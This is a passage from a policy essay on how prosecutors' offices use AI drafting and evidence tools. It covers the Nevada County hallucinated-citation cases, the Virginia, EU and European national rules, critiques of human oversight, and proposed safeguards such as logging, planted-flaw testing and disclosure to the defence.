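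The prosecutors would need realistic deadlines and caseloads, because someone with forty files waiting will check a memo less carefully than someone with an hour to spare. The experiment should also run for months. Virginia's judges responded most to their score when it was new, but prosecutors might rely on the memos more over time, checking every one in the first week and hardly any by the end of the year.

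## Drafting and evidence tools in prosecutors' offices

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like that on working prosecutors. The evidence on how their offices use AI comes mostly from interviews, companies' sales claims and a few publicized failures.

### What offices say they use

*AI & Prosecution*, a joint report by the Policing Project at New York University's law school and the Vanderbilt Project on Prosecution Policy, is one of the broadest American accounts of how prosecutors' offices use AI now and how they might use it later. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed prosecutors across the country. They recommend that offices disclose their use of AI, write clear policies, test and monitor their tools, keep people in charge and protect fundamental rights. Interviews are a good way to find out how offices use AI, but they can't show how often the tools fail.

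Prosecutors in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, used to copy digital evidence from hard drives and thumb drives sent in by a dozen agencies. The agencies now upload it to one portal, which also makes it easier to share with defence lawyers, according to Route Fifty's *Prosecutors turn to AI for evidence management and analysis* (2025). The portal doesn't make decisions, but having all the evidence in one place allows other software to search and summarise it.

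European prosecution services told the Council of Europe that they mostly use AI for simple tasks such as legal research, translation and removing names from decisions. A few, sometimes in pilot schemes, use it to analyse evidence, develop a prosecution strategy or predict how a case will end, and they said people check the results. Where prosecutors must judge the prospect of conviction before charging, as in England and Wales, predicting the outcome is close to recommending a charge.

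In Salt Lake County, prosecutors also use AI to examine opposing legal arguments, KSL reported. Gill keeps protected information in closed systems and expects his lawyers to read the sources themselves. In Ventura County, California, the district attorney and the public defender both see advantages and drawbacks in AI, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026). These accounts describe what the offices intend but don't show how carefully lawyers check the software's output in practice.

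### Products that draft charges and summarise evidence

Several companies sell tools that go further than Gill's office says it will. According to Pulvino and colleagues, ProsecutionAI says its software "prepares a first draft of potential charges" and cuts a day's work to an hour. The Thomson Reuters sales page *CoCounsel Legal* advertises first drafts of charging documents and plea agreements, summaries that help prosecutors approve charges, and comparisons with similar files to keep charging consistent.

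Thomson Reuters claims that the product can save each prosecutor up to 200 hours of drafting a year, about a tenth of a full-time job, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. The company suggests spending the time on serious cases and on victims, but it also advertises handling more cases without more staff. Prosecutors now drop some weak cases because they don't have time for them, and they might drop fewer if they could handle more.

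The company also says that AI guidance for newer prosecutors can reduce the burden of supervising them. Andrews and McCants see a danger in this, because junior prosecutors develop judgment by doing this work and having someone senior correct it. An office that supervises less today may have fewer people in ten years who can spot a bad draft.

Other products summarise evidence. TimePilot, made by the startup Tranquility AI, can search phone data, social media, jail calls and handwritten reports. Its customers include the district attorney's office in New Orleans, according to The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence*. McCord Larsen, a prosecutor in rural Idaho, said the tool saved him hours when he had a specific question about thousands of pictures and pages.

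TimePilot interprets evidence as well as finding documents. In a demonstration based on the Boston Marathon bombing, a user asks which leads about a suspect's travel to Russia need following up. The software lists steps that investigators should have taken and reasons why the trip was especially significant. A prosecutor can therefore receive an opinion about the case just by typing in a search.

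Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Record that a search can mislead even when every result is accurate. If a prosecutor asks for a gun, a red sweatshirt and a blue car, the software may find all three but miss evidence that points to someone else. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence that may help the defendant, but they can't hand over evidence they haven't noticed. Ian Adams, a criminologist who has evaluated one of these products, also considers omission a major weakness and thinks invented facts are unlikely. He doubts the software will save as much time as promised, because someone still has to check the evidence.

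Tranquility claims that its software cuts plea negotiations from an average of 30 days to three, and tells prosecutors to "get the pleas with TimePilot". Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the pleas are better, and a faster deal gives the defence lawyer less time to find what the summary left out.

### National services in the UAE and the Maldives

The Emirati assistant is used earlier, while prosecutors are still gathering evidence. Its developer, ai71 (2025), said in a press release that it summarises defendants' data and interview transcripts, suggests questions and flags inconsistencies in the answers. These suggestions could affect what evidence exists as well as how a prosecutor reads it. If the software keeps suggesting questions about contradictions but never suggests asking why a defendant stole, the file may contain no reason for leniency.

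The assistant also produces referral orders, the documents that send a case to court. ai71 doesn't say whether the software proposes the charge or only fills in a form with the prosecutor's chosen charge. The company's description of the product as "smart decision support" could fit either.

In August 2026, the Prosecutor General's Office of the Maldives published a plan for software that would turn investigation files into summaries and draft charge sheets, and for another tool that would check charging files for missing elements. The office says that a person will review every draft and that it won't use any of the tools on real cases until it has approved and registered them. It was still inviting companies to bid for the work, so the plan doesn't show how well the tools perform.

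### False citations in Nevada County

The best-documented case of prosecutors filing documents with apparent AI errors is in Nevada County, California. Much of the detail comes from Santina, White and colleagues' *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (2026). They represent one of the defendants and want a court to punish the prosecutors, but they attached many of the disputed filings, and the dates are easy to check.

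On August 8, 2025, a deputy district attorney asked a judge to reject Kalen Turner's claim that police had violated his rights. She quoted four cases in her brief, but the quoted words do not appear in any case. The judge raised the problem at a hearing on August 28 with Lydia Stuart, the office's second-in-command, and the office withdrew the brief that day. Stuart later said the office immediately warned its lawyers about AI and told them to check their earlier filings.

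Another deputy, Madison Maxwell, had filed a brief on August 13 opposing Taylor McGrath's request for mental health diversion. Nobody reported that brief. By the defence's count, Maxwell cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions and got only one entirely right.

After the warning, Maxwell filed two more briefs with false citations. One opposed diversion for Alvin Mosley and repeated nearly all the errors in the McGrath brief. The other urged an appeals court to keep Kyle Kjoller in jail before his trial. It cited three cases that don't exist, using the reference numbers of real decisions on unrelated subjects, such as whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon.

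Kjoller's lawyers spotted the errors and asked for sanctions. Maxwell told them she had been rushing and had confused real cases open in different browser tabs, according to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. Santina and colleagues say Stuart asked the defence to withdraw the sanctions request and suggested it was unethical. Stuart says she was only asking questions and mentioned a general rule against unfounded motions.

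The appeals court denied sanctions. In November the Nevada County District Attorney's Office admitted that a prosecutor had used AI in one filing, but District Attorney Jesse Wilson denied that AI had been used in the Kjoller and McGrath briefs. Maxwell then filed amended briefs against McGrath and Mosley that still contained false or unsupported citations, which brought the number of such briefs to six. Four days later Stuart told the court that the errors had been corrected.

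| Case | What the prosecutor opposed | Filed | Who found the errors | Fully corrected or offered for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Excluding evidence | August 8, 2025 | Judge | After 20 days |
| McGrath | Mental health diversion | August 13, 2025 | Defence | After 145 days |
| Kjoller | Release before trial | September 4, 2025 | Defence | After 176 days |
| Mosley | Mental health diversion | September 11, 2025 | Defence | After 126 days |

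In January 2026 the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider sanctions over a prosecutor's brief with erroneous citations. Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court steps in on AI-hallucinated prosecutor brief* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind to reach the state's highest court. Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* reports that the prosecutor's office conceded the next month that the citations had "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, meaning false information that a model presents as fact. The office also said it had reviewed 18 months of briefs and found only minor citation problems elsewhere. Santina and colleagues object that it didn't disclose how many briefs it had reviewed, how it had checked them or which ones had problems.

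Maxwell gave a different account in August 2026. In a sworn declaration described by Johnson, she said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and that her supervisor had refused to let her immediately report the mistakes and apologise for them. Maxwell was facing possible sanctions, so she had a reason to blame the office. CalMatters reported that she had joined the office in July 2024, straight from law school, and that she said she used AI to edit documents without knowing it could insert cases that don't exist.

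Days after Maxwell's declaration became public, the appeals court appointed a judge to take evidence and consider whether to sanction the district attorney. No findings had appeared by early December.

Much about the case is still uncertain. Maxwell says she can't tell which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from the effects of poorly controlled diabetes. A record of her prompts and each version of the document might have shown where each error came from. If her account is right, it weakens the common assurance that a human wrote the document and AI only polished it.

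The false citations may not have changed any outcome. The appeals court agreed that Kjoller's detention was unlawful, but a lower court had ordered the detention before Maxwell filed her brief. Kjoller was later convicted on several felony firearms charges, according to Government Technology.

### What such cases can't show

In a second case, in February 2026, a Wisconsin judge sanctioned Kenosha County district attorney Xavier Solis for using AI without disclosing it and for citing false cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Solis had been opposing a request to dismiss burglary charges against two men. The judge dismissed the case, but CBS News' *Kenosha County, Wisconsin judge sanctions prosecutor over AI use in court filings* reported that lawyers said it was for other reasons.

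These cases show that AI errors can get past an elected prosecutor and a supervisor, but nobody has published the number of AI-assisted briefs that either office filed, so an error rate can't be calculated. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who collects such cases, has counted more than 130 in California, according to CalMatters, but his count includes all kinds of lawyers and people representing themselves.

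Which cases become known also depends on who checks the citations. Nevada County's public defender has less than half the district attorney's budget, so its lawyers can't look up every citation. The California Public Defenders Association argues that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light than others'. This is plausible, but the association made the claim while arguing for sanctions.

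### Why a missing reason is harder to catch

Anyone can expose a false citation by searching for the case. The *Kjoller v. Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter*, sent to the court in November 2025, calls false citations "the tip of the iceberg" and warns of errors that are harder to detect, such as a real case cited for an invented holding, though a reader can still find that error by reading the case.

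An AI draft can omit a reason for leniency without containing any error that a citation checker would find. Suppose a draft charges a man with robbery, cites the right law and describes the struggle accurately, but doesn't mention that he is nineteen, has no record and would qualify for diversion. His lawyer knows his age and can ask for diversion, but she can't tell whether the prosecutor considered and rejected it or never thought of it.

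Prosecutors don't normally explain in the charging document why they chose one charge over another. Andrews and McCants point out that neither the complaint nor the indictment in the Albuquerque shooting included any of the reasoning for charging assault rather than attempted murder. A prosecutor who had carefully weighed mercy and rejected it might have filed the same document as one who had simply signed a draft.

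Four of the six Nevada County briefs opposed mental health diversion. The defence could prove that the citations were false, but it could not establish whether anyone in the office had seriously considered agreeing to treatment, and correcting every citation would not have answered that question.

This difference could badly distort the public record. Suppose that 100 AI drafts contain a false citation and another 100 omit a strong reason for diversion. If lawyers catch 50 of the false citations and two of the omissions, false citations will make up 96 percent of the known errors, although the two problems are equally common. In laboratory tests, models recommended charges despite serious flaws in the police report, which is one reason to look for the less visible errors.

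An office could notice some omissions more easily if it wrote down its criteria for diversion. Andrews and McCants suggest using AI to compare cases with approved policy and flag departures, which prosecutors would have to explain. Such a tool could flag the nineteen-year-old's case before anyone charged him. It would be less useful when the reason for leniency was unusual and nobody had thought to include it in the criteria, such as the reason that led Adam Foss to spare the young computer thief.

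### From the police report to the charge

Missing facts are even harder to notice when AI also wrote the police report. Tools such as Axon's Draft One draft a report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer then edits and signs it. Techdirt describes one such report from Heber City, Utah, in which the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because it had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. No prosecutor would believe that, but a line from a television crime drama might seem plausible.

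The prosecutor's office for the Seattle area has told police not to use AI to write reports, according to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. Officers there must correct the text and swear that it is accurate, but a prosecutor named Clark warned that some errors are so small that officers will miss them. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) uses the office as a case study. The group's announcement of the brief cites independent research that found no significant time savings, which weakens the main argument for accepting the risk.

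A second tool may then summarise the report. *AI criminal case document drafting*, marketing material from the software company VIDIZMO, says that prosecutors have only minutes to screen files with hundreds of pages and hours of video, so in practice they base their decisions on the detective's summary. VIDIZMO has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the account fits what Natapoff found about misdemeanour screening. A third tool can then draft the charge from the summary.

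In the jacket case, the camera might record the guard shouting "he hit me" but not the man mumbling that he forgot he was wearing the jacket. The first tool writes that the man struck the guard. The second shortens this to "suspect assaulted guard while fleeing with stolen goods", and the third drafts a robbery charge. An officer, a detective and a prosecutor each approve a document that matches the one before it, but none of them has watched the video, which shows that the guard grabbed the man first.

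Small losses add up along the way. If each tool keeps a particular fact 95 percent of the time, and nobody goes back to the source, the fact reaches the charging draft in about 86 percent of cases:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

If three tools worked in sequence and each omitted a given fact 5% of the time, about 143 of 1,000 drafts would lack it, compared with 50 with only one tool. This calculation assumes that the tools make mistakes independently. Real tools might all drop the same kind of fact, which would make the total loss smaller. They might also treat an earlier tool's guess as established, which would make an error look more certain at each step.

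Each of these tools exists, but there is no public case in which all three were used on one file and nobody read the source. Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks that language models could do in England and Wales within five years. These include transcribing and translating an interview, writing the witness statement, finding passages in different statements that support each other, and preparing a report for the charging decision. If the same model wrote two of the statements, their similar wording could look like agreement between witnesses.

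The prosecutor may not know that AI helped produce the evidence. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of software that makes a blurred number plate readable by adding detail that wasn't in the image. Police then trace the car's owner and write only that they identified the vehicle from the footage. Judges have not settled when prosecutors must disclose that AI helped produce evidence or reach a conclusion, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* (2026).

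Refusing AI-written police reports, as the Seattle-area office has done, removes the first tool but not the other two. An office could also test the whole chain of tools on a random sample of cases each month. A prosecutor who hadn't seen the AI drafts would watch the video, read the file and list the facts that mattered to the charge, and a supervisor would compare that list with the drafts. If the office found no serious omissions in 300 such checks, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of cases had one.

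## Laws and policies that require a human decision

Few laws require a prosecutor's office to run checks like these. Most rules on AI in prosecution require only that a person make or review the decision. These rules differ in what the defence learns about the software and in who can enforce them.

Virginia has a statute on AI in criminal cases. The European Union's AI Act is a general law with stricter duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) sets out guidelines for the Justice Studies Center of the Americas, a regional body. In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) provides a voluntary framework for agencies considering AI tools.

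| Text | What a person must do | What the defence must learn | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's 2025 statute | Make every decision about prosecution | Nothing specific | No one named; defendants can raise existing objections |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Oversee the system and be able to reject its output | On request, the system's role in a decision, with exceptions | National regulators |
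| Justice Studies Center guidelines | Charge, negotiate and critically review AI output | That prosecutors used AI, and what it did | Each office's own managers |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Review with enough time, information and authority to override | "Meaningful information" about AI's role in the case | No one; agencies choose whether to follow it |

### Virginia's statute

State delegate Cliff Hayes, who introduced Virginia's HB 1642, wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session, and likely for years* (2025). The version that first passed the House of Delegates prohibited using AI output as the "sole basis" for a decision, according to VPAP's *Artificial intelligence-based tool; definition, use of tool* (2025). The final act (Virginia General Assembly, 2025), approved on April 2, 2025, has no such clause.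 The Code of Virginia instead requires "the involvement of a human decision-maker".

The change could matter in a case like that of the man with the jacket, if a prosecutor read only an AI memo before signing a robbery charge. Under the House version, the man's lawyer could have argued that the memo was the sole basis for the charge. Under the final text, the prosecutor has probably complied, because she was involved and made the decision.

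The statute covers tools that "generate recommendations or predictions". Software that only summarises a file may fall outside it, even though a summary can determine the outcome of a case. The statute also preserves existing legal objections to AI recommendations but creates no new ones, and defendants can't challenge a tool they don't know about.

A 2026 bill, HB 1294, would deal with part of that problem. According to PRIA's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tools; covered artificial intelligence, disclosure of use*, police would have to disclose their use of AI in an investigation, and the accused could read the disclosure. Police would also have to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final version, with a record of who changed it. The attorney general or a local resident could sue an agency that broke the rules, but only a police agency, so the lawsuits probably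 wouldn't cover a prosecutor's own charging tool. The House has put the bill off until 2027.

### Whether the EU AI Act reaches charging decisions

Annex III of the AI Act lists five high-risk uses of AI in law enforcement: assessing who might become a victim, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during an investigation or prosecution. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count public prosecutors as law enforcement authorities, but recommending a charge isn't one of the five uses.

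Some tools in a prosecutor's office would still qualify. The Commission's examples include software that assesses a witness's credibility from inconsistencies in statements and a score that police use to estimate whether a detained young person will reoffend. That score closely resembles Durham's HART tool. Tools that only search, transcribe, translate or arrange evidence in a timeline are not on the list.

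A separate entry, on the administration of justice, is more relevant to programs that draft charging memos. It covers AI that helps a "judicial authority" research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Such a program does both. But the European Commission says that whether prosecutors count as a judicial authority depends on their independence and on what they use the tool for.

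The Commission suggests using rulings on European arrest warrants as guidance. In one, the EU's Court of Justice held that certain German prosecutors' offices were not independent enough because the government could influence their decisions. In a related case, it accepted Lithuania's prosecutor general. The same software might therefore be high-risk in Lithuania but not in Germany. Even an independent prosecutor might fall outside the entry, because the draft ties judicial functions to deciding cases, and filing a charge arguably only starts a case.

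A charging tool could also qualify as profiling if it evaluated someone's personal characteristics. Software that used the man's age and clean record to assess whether he should get diversion might count, while software that only matched the police report to an offence might not. A tool could therefore face stricter rules because it took reasons for mercy into account.

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that a high-risk tool remains high-risk under the Act even with a person in charge. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with that classification. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and reject its output.

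These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For systems that public authorities already use by that date, the deadline is 2 August 2030, which datalawgy also notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), so its reading of the annex could still change.

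### National rules in Europe

Until the duties start, European prosecutors mostly work under national rules. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors' *Thematic study of the CCPE on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) collected replies from 31 countries and found that few had legislation specifically on prosecutors' use of AI.

Germany reported that its constitution requires humans to make prosecutorial decisions. Slovenian law lets automated processing contribute to a decision that affects someone's rights, as long as a prosecutor makes the final decision. Denmark allows prosecutors to use AI to develop strategy and predict outcomes, but not to make decisions. In France, prosecutors are testing outcome predictions in routine traffic cases, and a prosecutor must verify each prediction.

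Finland's prosecution service advises against using AI even to draft official decisions. This keeps prosecutors from anchoring on an AI draft, but gives up most of the time that drafting tools could save.

The countries differ more on disclosure. Latvian prosecutors must tell the court and the defence when they use AI, and German case files must state when investigators used it. Luxembourg's prosecutors use Microsoft Copilot to analyse documents and draft text without telling the defence. Slovakia doesn't notify the defence either, on the grounds that its prosecutors use AI only for tasks such as legal research and translation.

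Latvia's rule may soon matter for charging, because its prosecution service is developing software for more consistent decisions on petty crimes such as minor theft. Prosecution services described their own rules in the survey, and the Council did not check whether prosecutors follow them.

### Guidelines with a fuller definition of oversight

The two sets of guidelines are more specific about what the human has to do. Pizarro Zúñiga says that AI may never replace a prosecutor's decision to charge, ask for a suspect's detention or negotiate an outcome. He also treats summaries and forecasts as high-risk when prosecutors use them to build a case. That category would include the misleading summary in the jacket case, which Virginia's statute may not cover.

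He points out that administrative staff already make many routine decisions that the law reserves for prosecutors. If AI made such a decision and no prosecutor really intervened, a court might find the decision invalid. Defendants would then have a way to enforce the rule, but only if they could find out how the decision was made.

The Council on Criminal Justice classifies any AI that influences charging or pleas as substantial-risk. It defines meaningful oversight as documented, accountable review by someone who has the relevant information, enough time, training, and the authority to override the AI. The head of the agency should approve the tool in writing, and independent experts should test it on representative data.

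These conditions are much more demanding than "involvement", but the task force leaves outside enforcement for future work. The three examples in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) cover police reports, public defenders and prisons, so prosecutors still have no worked example. Astrachan and colleagues warn that agencies without technical expertise may end up with uneven and superficial oversight.

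### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green cites research suggesting that people are bad at this. The rules can still make a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

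Green's argument applies well to busy prosecutors' offices. A prosecutor with 40 files to clear in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and a law that requires her involvement doesn't give her more time. Pizarro Zúñiga similarly asks whether "nominal human oversight" protects anyone's rights when caseloads are so high.

People don't always defer to software. Virginia's judges sometimes overrode the risk score, but their overrides favoured some groups over others.

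Rules that require a human decision have purposes besides catching errors. They prohibit fully automatic charging, give supervisors a specific person to question, and leave room for mercy in circumstances the software's designers never considered. These are good reasons to keep a human decision-maker, but having one does not necessarily make the tool safe.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. No office could currently provide that evidence for charging recommendations without an experiment on working prosecutors. A strict version of Green's rule could therefore block useful tools, although an office could gather the evidence by testing its oversight on closed cases before using a tool on real defendants.

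His critique is strongest against Virginia's wording, which a prosecutor could satisfy without reading the police report, and weaker against a rule that requires giving reviewers enough time and testing whether they catch mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

If prosecutors recorded their own decision before opening the AI's recommendation, the recommendation could not anchor their first judgment. California's race-blind charging law already requires two recorded decisions, so the procedure is practical on a large scale. But prosecutors there make the first decision from a redacted file, and they don't receive an AI recommendation before the second. Requiring prosecutors to decide before they see an AI charging recommendation is still only a proposal.

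The first record would have to include the offence and the proposed plea terms, as well as the decision whether to charge, to avoid the gap in California's law. The prosecutor would also need the original evidence, because an AI summary that left out the man's explanation would influence her before she recorded anything.

### Logging drafts and overrides

Pizarro Zúñiga recommends logging the input data, the model's version and output, the human review and the final decision. Such a log would help an office trace mistakes, such as Nevada County's false citations, to their source.

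The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to record a reason for every override of an AI recommendation and to publish how often overrides happen. If only overrides need a reason, prosecutors may hesitate to disagree with the AI, so an office could ask for a short reason either way.

The published override rate would also be hard to interpret. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each office rejects 100. The first rejects 80 wrong recommendations and 20 sound ones, while the second rejects 10 wrong recommendations and 90 sound ones. Both would report an override rate of 10 percent, although the first lets through 20 errors and the second 90.

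Some records already exist, such as California's record of changed charging decisions. These guidelines only recommend a full log of AI charging drafts and overrides, and Virginia's pending bill would require something similar only for police reports.

### Testing with planted flaws

A prosecutor's office could learn which of the two offices it resembles by mixing closed files with known flaws into its ordinary work. Supervisors would remove these files before anyone filed a charge. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

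If 20 prosecutors each received five files over several months, each with a planted flaw, and caught 60 of the 100 flaws, the office could estimate its true detection rate at roughly 50 to 70 percent. It could then compare that figure with the rate for similar files without AI memos. This would test for the failure Green worries about most, a reviewer who is present but misses the mistake.

Researchers tested ChatGPT with planted flaws in the study of 20 arrests, but they have apparently not tried planting flaws as a routine check on prosecutors who use AI. Staff might learn to recognise the test files, and supervisors can plant only the kinds of flaws they think of. The method is also better suited to catching clear legal errors than to checking judgments about mercy, where experienced prosecutors may disagree about the right answer.

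### Publishing declination rates

A tool that favors prosecution by default could gradually reduce the number of cases an office turns down, even if each memo looked reasonable. If the office regularly published how many cases it declined, voters could see the change. An office can publish this data without using AI. Cook County, Illinois, began publishing data on individual felony cases in 2018, including cases that prosecutors rejected at screening. Using such data to monitor a charging tool is only a proposal.

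The number of cases an office declines is hard to interpret without the number later dismissed. Suppose an office declined 20 of every 100 shoplifting cases before it bought a tool and 12 afterward. Police could have started bringing stronger cases, but if later dismissals rose from 15 to 23 over the same period, the office had more likely begun to charge weak cases it used to decline. An office should therefore publish both figures for each type of offence, and separate cases in which prosecutors used AI from those in which they didn't.

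Publishing declination rates could also make prosecutors harsher, since an election opponent could use a high rate against a district attorney. Publishing dismissals too would at least show the downside of charging too readily.

### What the defence can see

Defence access addresses a different problem, which is that the office may never notice an omission the defendant would recognise immediately. If the man with the jacket could read the AI summary, he could point out that it left out his explanation and the guard's first grab. Latvia's rule shows that a prosecution service can adopt a general duty to disclose AI use, but learning only that prosecutors used AI would help this defendant much less than seeing the summary.

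Prosecutors would probably object that their internal memos are confidential. American federal rules generally protect such documents so lawyers can write frankly about weaknesses in their cases. An office could instead disclose the facts given to the software and the summary it produced, but withhold the prosecutor's opinions. A judge could privately review anything in dispute.

The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its content. Virginia's pending bill would allow up to 30 days after an arrest to disclose AI use. A jailed defendant who could go home the same day by pleading guilty might not learn of the AI use until after the plea. To be useful in plea bargaining, the disclosure would have to come with the offer.

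### California's Racial Justice Act

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics about other cases to prove that an office charges Black and white people differently, which one defendant's file can't show. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) explains that the Act rejects the approach of *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required proof of intentional discrimination in the defendant's own case.

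A defendant can argue that prosecutors in the county sought more severe charges against him than against similar people of other races, or that he received a more severe sentence than they did. To get a hearing, he must present facts that indicate a "substantial likelihood" of a violation, and he can ask the court to order prosecutors to hand over data.

The law is in force, but defendants have struggled to use its statistical provisions. According to Komarla, a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had decided a statistical claim on its merits after a hearing. The courts denied two of the claims because they rejected the expert's method and wanted examples of people prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct.

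Komarla's organisation, Redo.io, built a free tool that uses 95,000 prison records to prepare such claims. A lawyer chooses a group of similar cases, ordinary software does the calculations, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, writes up the results as a report. Komarla estimates that this takes about an hour, compared with weeks or months when a lawyer has to obtain the data and hire a statistician.

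An example with invented numbers shows what the report has to explain. Suppose 80 of 200 Black people convicted of robbery received extra prison time for having a gun, compared with 40 of 200 white people. The *relative risk* compares the two rates, while the *odds ratio* compares the odds:

Relative risk = (80 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 200) = 2

Odds ratio = (80 × 160) ÷ (120 × 40) ≈ 2.7

Both numbers describe the same gap, but a careless writer could make it sound larger by saying that Black defendants were 2.7 times as likely to get the extra time. Sample size matters too. A chi-square test, which measures how surprising a gap would be if race made no difference, gives about 19 here, above the conventional significance threshold of 3.84. With the same rates but only 10 people in each group, the result would be about 0.95, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

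To test the model, Komarla had people trained in statistics grade 30 of its reports from 0 to 1. The reports averaged 0.80 for explaining the margin of error around the odds ratio but only 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample size, so lawyers would need to check them for overstated findings. The model was also instructed to attribute disparities to systemic factors rather than inherent criminal behaviour. The calculations alone can't establish their cause, so a prosecutor could fairly object that the report assumed part of what the defence had to prove.

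The tool is also better suited to sentencing claims than to charging claims. Its records leave out misdemeanours, charges that didn't lead to a conviction and cases that didn't end in prison. If prosecutors declined or reduced charges for white defendants more often, much of the evidence would be missing from those records.

Logs from a charging tool could supply those missing cases, including the examples of similar conduct that judges have asked for. But equal recommendations for people with similar criminal records could still reflect unequal policing. The Act partly accounts for this. When a defendant's conviction history is relevant to the comparison, the court must consider any evidence that racial profiling or biased policing may have affected it.
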